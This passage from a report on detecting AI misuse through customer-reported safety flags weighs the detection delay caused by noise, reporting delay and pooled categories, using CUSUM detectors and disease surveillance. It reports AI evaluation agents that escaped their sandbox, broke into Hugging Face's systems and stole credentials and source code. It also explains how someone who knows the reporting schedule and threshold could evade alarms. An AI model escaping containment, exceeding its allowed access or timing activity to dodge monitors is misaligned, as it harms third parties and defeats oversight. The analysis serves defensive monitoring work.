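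A possible compromise is to name the categories after the response a flag needs instead of its subject. Stolen credentials and runaway agents could go under "act now", and research that looks dangerous under "ask the customer". The provider would know how quickly to respond, and the drug company's virology flags would share a label with flags on other sensitive subjects. But the provider still couldn't restrict biology alone without learning that biology was the subject.

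## Measured losses in detection from noise, delay and pooled categories

Noise, delay and broad categories all make a burst of flags harder to notice. Arithmetic on one invented company can't show how much detection a real monitoring system would lose. The closest evidence comes from disease surveillance, where analysts also watch counts for bursts, and from experiments on simulated data. Reports on three recent incidents also give some information about how quickly AI misuse can happen.

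### Outbreaks and flags

Laboratories in England and Wales reported the infectious organisms they identified to a central database. According to *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, a program searched the past week's reports for signs of an outbreak every weekend. An AI provider that receives only flags has a similar task. Each organism, like each customer, has its own baseline rate, and one extra case rarely means much. The number of laboratories sending reports also varied from week to week, as the number of employees using an AI model does.

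The most important limit of the comparison is that a disease does not react to being watched. A person who knows that flags go out on Sunday nights can do the damage on a Monday, and one who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it. Detection rates from disease surveillance are therefore probably too high for deliberate misuse, though they may be about right for a careless employee or a malfunctioning AI agent. A late alarm is also more useful in an epidemic, where it can still prevent later infections, than after a database theft, which it can't undo.

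Patients' privacy is also easier to protect. A patient usually adds one case to the count, so noise that protects one patient hardly hides an outbreak. The invented drug company wants to hide a project that adds 252 flags. If a health agency protected individual patients with little loss of detection, that would not show that a provider could protect whole projects with as little loss.

### The cumulative-sum detector

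Many of the experiments on noise use the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises when a count looks more like a burst than like an ordinary day. If $x_t$ is the count on day $t$, and the average is $\lambda_0$ ordinarily and $\lambda_1$ during a burst, the score is

$$S_t = \max(0, S_{t-1}) + \ln\frac{P(x_t \mid \lambda_1)}{P(x_t \mid \lambda_0)}.$$

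The last term is that day's log-likelihood ratio. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $b$. A negative score counts as zero the next day, so a long quiet period can't delay the response to a later burst.

For the invented company, with averages of 4 and 16, each day adds $1.39x_t - 12$ to the score. An ordinary day with 4 flags lowers the score by 6.5, and a project day with 16 raises it by 10.2. With a threshold of 6.9, either 14 flags in a single day or 11 flags one day and 12 the next would raise an alarm. A rule that judged each day separately might miss the two-day case.

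Statisticians judge such a detector by the average time between false alarms and the average delay before a true one. Xie and Zhang (2025) explain in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* that setting the threshold at $b = \ln\gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ reports between false alarms. The delay is then roughly $\ln\gamma / I$ reports, where $I$ is the average daily rise in the score during a burst. A threshold of 6.9 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms. The project would usually set off the alarm on its first or second day. A smaller campaign that raised the average from 4 flags to 6 would take about 16 days to detect.

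A thousand days between false alarms for each customer may be too short for a large provider, because 10,000 innocent customers could then produce as many as 10 false alarms a day. The provider could cut that to one a day by raising the threshold to 9.2, and the detection delay would grow by only a third because it depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$.

The detector also requires a rough estimate of the burst's size. If the provider tuned it to 12 extra flags a day, a campaign that added 2 would lower the score on an average day and seldom raise an alarm. Xie and Zhang assume that the averages before and after the change are known, and they leave bursts of unknown size for future work.

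### Detectors with added noise

*Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (2018) presented the first change-point detectors with a differential privacy guarantee. Its method for live data uses a noisy test to find a block of recent observations that probably contains a change, then estimates when in that block the change occurred.

Xie and Zhang use a simpler method. They run the ordinary cumulative-sum detector, but add fresh Laplace noise to the score each day and noise to the threshold once. They make only the time of the alarm public. The scale of the noise is $2\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one observation can change the score. The earlier method needs noise two to four times as large for the same guarantee.

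They proved that if ε is at least $2\Delta$, privacy has almost no effect on the delay when false alarms are very rare. If ε is smaller, the delay they can guarantee grows by a factor of about $2\Delta/\varepsilon$. They then tested the method on simulated data, with 10,000 runs for each setting.

| Simulated data | Change in the average | ε tested | Delay compared with no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
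| Laplace distribution | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | Close at 0.8 and 1, longer below |
| Laplace distribution | 0 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 2 | The same at 2, longer below |
| Normal distribution | 0 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Close at 1 and 1.5 |
| Normal distribution | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 4 | Close at 4, longer below |

A larger change needs a larger ε to avoid added delay, because a single observation then has more influence on the score. The earlier method took substantially longer than the new one at every privacy level compared.

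These tests don't closely match the flag problem. The changes were very small, between about a tenth and a half of a standard deviation, while the virology project shifts the daily count by 6. For the change from 0 to 0.2, the formula gives a delay of about 370 observations even without privacy, or more than a year of daily reports. In the tests with normal distributions, Xie and Zhang also set δ to 0.1, which is very large for a number meant to cover rare failures.

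The unit of privacy matters as much here as it does for counts. One flag changes the invented company's score by 1.39, so protecting single flags would add almost no delay if ε were at least 2.8. Protecting all 12 of the project's flags on one day at ε = 1 would multiply the guaranteed delay by about 33, from the formula's 0.7 days to 23, and the project would be over by then. The 23 days is an upper limit, and nobody knows whether a better method could lower it. The privacy guarantee would also cover only one day's flags, not the whole project.

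Whoever runs this detector sees the exact counts, so the customer or trusted hardware would have to run it. The customer could instead add noise to each count before sending it to the provider, which is called local privacy. *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) finds that the delay then grows with $1/\alpha^2$, where α is a privacy parameter like ε and is at most 1. Halving α makes the delay about four times as long.

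Suppose the invented company adds noise with a standard deviation of 17 to each daily count, enough to protect the project's 12 flags on any one day at ε = 1. If the provider adds up the noisy counts from the project's first day and accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, its chance of detecting the project would be about 30% after one week, 60% after two and 80% after three. With exact counts, it would be 96% on the first day. The real loss would be larger, because a provider would not know which day to start adding from.

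Better processing can recover some accuracy. *Adaptively Sharing Real-Time Aggregate with Differential Privacy* (Fan and Xiong, 2012) describes a system for publishing live statistics, such as influenza and traffic data. The system takes noisy measurements only at selected times, which saves privacy budget, and filters them using the pattern of earlier values to reduce the noise.

Filtering daily counts and skipping some measurements works best when each day's count is close to the previous day's. On the first day of a burst, a filter designed for steady counts may treat the high figure as noise, or the system may take no measurement. The published counts could then be more accurate on average but trigger an alarm later. Tests of such a system for flags should therefore measure the delay before an alarm as well as the average error.

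### Late reports

A reporting delay does more harm when the danger spreads faster. *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control* (Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues, 2015) found that Dutch doctors and laboratories reported hepatitis A and B quickly enough to help prevent outbreaks, but not measles, mumps, whooping cough or shigellosis. Hepatitis A typically takes about four weeks to cause symptoms, and shigellosis only a day or two. A weekly report is too slow for a stolen password, as it is for shigellosis.

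Reporting is one part of the delay. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* measured each step for outbreaks in the World Health Organization's African Region. Health workers detected cholera and plague outbreaks in less than 3 days, but took 18 days to detect Marburg virus. They usually notified the next level of the health system within a day of detection. Exceptions include malaria, which took 45 days, and meningitis, which took 103, but neither figure has any statistical spread, so each may come from a single outbreak.

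Weekly batches would reverse this pattern for AI. A classifier can judge a request within seconds, or at the next scan if it looks at patterns, but the flag would then take an average of three and a half days to reach the provider. Most of the delay would be deliberate, so the provider and customer could shorten it without improving the classifier.

Delays that vary in length can also make a sudden outbreak look like a gradual rise, because some cases arrive within days and others take weeks. The English and Welsh program counted cases by the date of the report, because counting by the date of the patient's first specimen would have required a model of the delays. Suppose a misuse campaign adds 14 flags a week to the invented company's usual 28. In an exact weekly count, the rise is 2.6 standard deviations. If the company delayed each flag by zero, one or two weeks at random, only a third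 of the extra flags would reach the first report, and the rise would be 0.9 standard deviations.

Health agencies correct for late reports by nowcasting, or estimating the current number of cases from the incomplete reports so far. For example, if 40% of cases are usually reported within three days, 40 reports in that time suggest about 100 cases. *An application of nowcasting methods* does this for norovirus in England in the winter of 2023/24, using the date of each specimen and the date its record reached the national database.

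A provider could do the same with delayed flags if it knew the usual pattern of delays and each flag still carried its original time. This would recover some of the lost speed but also reveal when the virology project began. Removing the original times would hide that date better, but the provider would then see only the gradual rise. Nowcasting also depends on the delays staying much the same, which a dishonest customer could prevent by holding back its flags during a misuse campaign.

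### Merged categories and regions

Health agencies must decide whether to count cases by town or by country, and by disease or by broad group of symptoms. A larger group has a more stable count, but a local outbreak changes it less. The cumulative-sum formula converts this tradeoff into days of delay. In the table, the provider sees either the invented company's 4 daily biology flags or a pool of 100 flags of all kinds. In both cases, it expects at least 1,000 days between false alarms.

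| Extra flags a day | Delay with biology flags alone | Delay with the pooled count |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 to 2 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 16 days | 348 days |

With pooled categories, the provider would therefore detect a large campaign after about a week and a half, but a small one only after almost a year. If the other flags came in clusters, so that the variance of the pooled count was three times its average, even the large campaign would take about 29 days to detect.

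Separate counts have a drawback too, because a provider watching 25 categories, each with its own detector, could get 25 times as many false alarms. Raising every threshold to bring the total down would lengthen the delay for the small campaign from 16 days to 23, which is still far less than 348. Pooling might help if a campaign spread its flags thinly over many categories, but a provider with separate counts could add those counts together.

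Health researchers can also protect patients' locations without merging regions. *A Novel, Context-Sensitive Approach to Anonymizing Spatial Surveillance Data* describes moving each patient's recorded location by a distance based on the local population density. A short move is probably enough to hide someone in a crowded city. The equivalent for flags would be to blur the category more for customers in rare fields, such as the small virology firm that pooling protects poorly. But the category would then be least informative for the companies whose work is closest to the dangerous kind.

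### The speed of recorded misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on roughly 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a handful of cases, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, then spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts as it found them.

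The report gives no start date, but the work continued across sessions over several days. Claude needed one to four hours for one example stage and two to six for another. A daily count would have arrived too late to stop such a stage, but perhaps early enough to protect some of the remaining targets. A weekly count might have arrived too late to protect them.

Either count would have helped only if the classifiers had flagged requests. Anthropic says the tasks looked legitimate in isolation, so a classifier that checked one request at a time might have produced few flags. The request rate, which peaked at several a second, was a clearer sign, and a provider that hosts the model can see it without any flags.

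Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another operation, in which Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly 50 organisations. The account does not give the operation's length or the signal that exposed it, but one continuous line of work produced more than a dozen results in a single month, so the operation probably lasted at least that long. Weekly counts would have been frequent enough to interrupt work on that timescale, provided the work set off flags. They would not have stopped a break-in as fast as another in the same report, in which criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

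Stolen access keys are more relevant to the invented company, because the thief's flags appear in the victim's record. Anthropic reports that criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks. If a thief added 2 biology flags a day to the company's usual 4, the cumulative-sum detector would take about 16 days on average, by which time only about five days of misuse would be left to prevent. Another attacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them. If that attacker had spread the same 2 flags a day evenly over four companies like the invented one, detection would have taken about 230 days at each. A specific alert for stolen credentials, which EFS can produce, could be much faster because one alert may be enough.

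The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has the most detailed timeline. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July 2026 when AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI's technical report dates the first known disclosure of data from Hugging Face's production system to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By early Sunday, the agents had administrator access to parts of the company's computing infrastructure. They downloaded source code at 00:50 on Monday.

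A daily count sent at midnight UTC would have arrived about 19 hours after the first disclosure, too late to protect the first credentials but before the source code theft. A weekly count sent at midnight on Sunday would have arrived 50 minutes before that theft. Counts from earlier in the week could have been more useful, because the agents had reached the internet on 8 July.

In this case, however, a count of flags might not have revealed the escape. OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the test. It says they would have flagged high-risk outputs, but the evaluation consisted of hacking tasks, so they would probably have flagged many outputs even if every agent had stayed within bounds.

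OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity. They traced it to the same type of evaluation but decided not to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, they took the affected system offline, and the cyber evaluations resumed two days later. Faster reporting would have achieved little unless someone had acted on it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

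Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its AI-assisted monitoring found the attack by connecting several security signals. At OpenAI, a security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts on 19 July, and staff found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the next day. Neither company found the attack by counting safety flags, although the number of actions was certainly large enough to notice. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or about 3,900 a day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, much sooner than any daily or weekly report would.

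| Case | Known length | What exposed it | Could daily counts have helped? | Could weekly counts have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | At least several days | Sustained activity | Perhaps, for later targets | Less likely |
| Operation against about 50 organisations | Probably at least a month | Not published | Yes, if it set off flags | Yes, if it set off flags |
| Attack on Hugging Face | About four and a half days | Security alerts at both companies | Only for later thefts, and only if the escape stood out | Almost certainly too late |

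### Data for a test on AI flags

None of the experiments on noise or delay used AI flags. The incident reports also omit the figures needed to judge a reporting scheme, such as how many flags each campaign triggered per day and when the first flag occurred.

A provider could fill much of this gap from its own records. For each confirmed case of misuse, it would need the time, category and severity of every flag, and the dates when the misuse began and ended. For ordinary customers, it would need at least a year of flag records, daily request volumes and the dates of classifier updates. Researchers could then add the flags from a real misuse case to an ordinary customer's record and run the same detector on exact, noisy, delayed and pooled versions of the combined record. Comparing detection power and delay at a fixed false-alarm rate would show how much each kind of protection weakens or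 slows detection.

Customers would have to supply the dates of their lawful projects so that researchers could tell whether an unexplained burst in an "ordinary" record was a vaccine project or undetected misuse. A drug company would be reluctant to publish such dates, but it could give them to an independent auditor, who would label the bursts without telling the provider what caused them. The provider could run an openly published test program on its own systems and release only the resulting rates.

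Such a test would still overstate detection, because a provider's confirmed cases are only the ones it caught. A campaign that set off three flags in a year may not be in the records. The records also cover people who didn't know how the new reporting scheme would work. Testing the scheme against people who do know would require a team that knew the schedule and the threshold and tried to stay unnoticed.

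Anthropic could start with the daily flag counts for the accounts it banned over the 2025 espionage campaign, from the first request to the last ban. Because those accounts are banned, the counts would reveal little about any lawful customer. They would show whether a daily or weekly report could have exposed the campaign sooner than Anthropic's own monitoring did.
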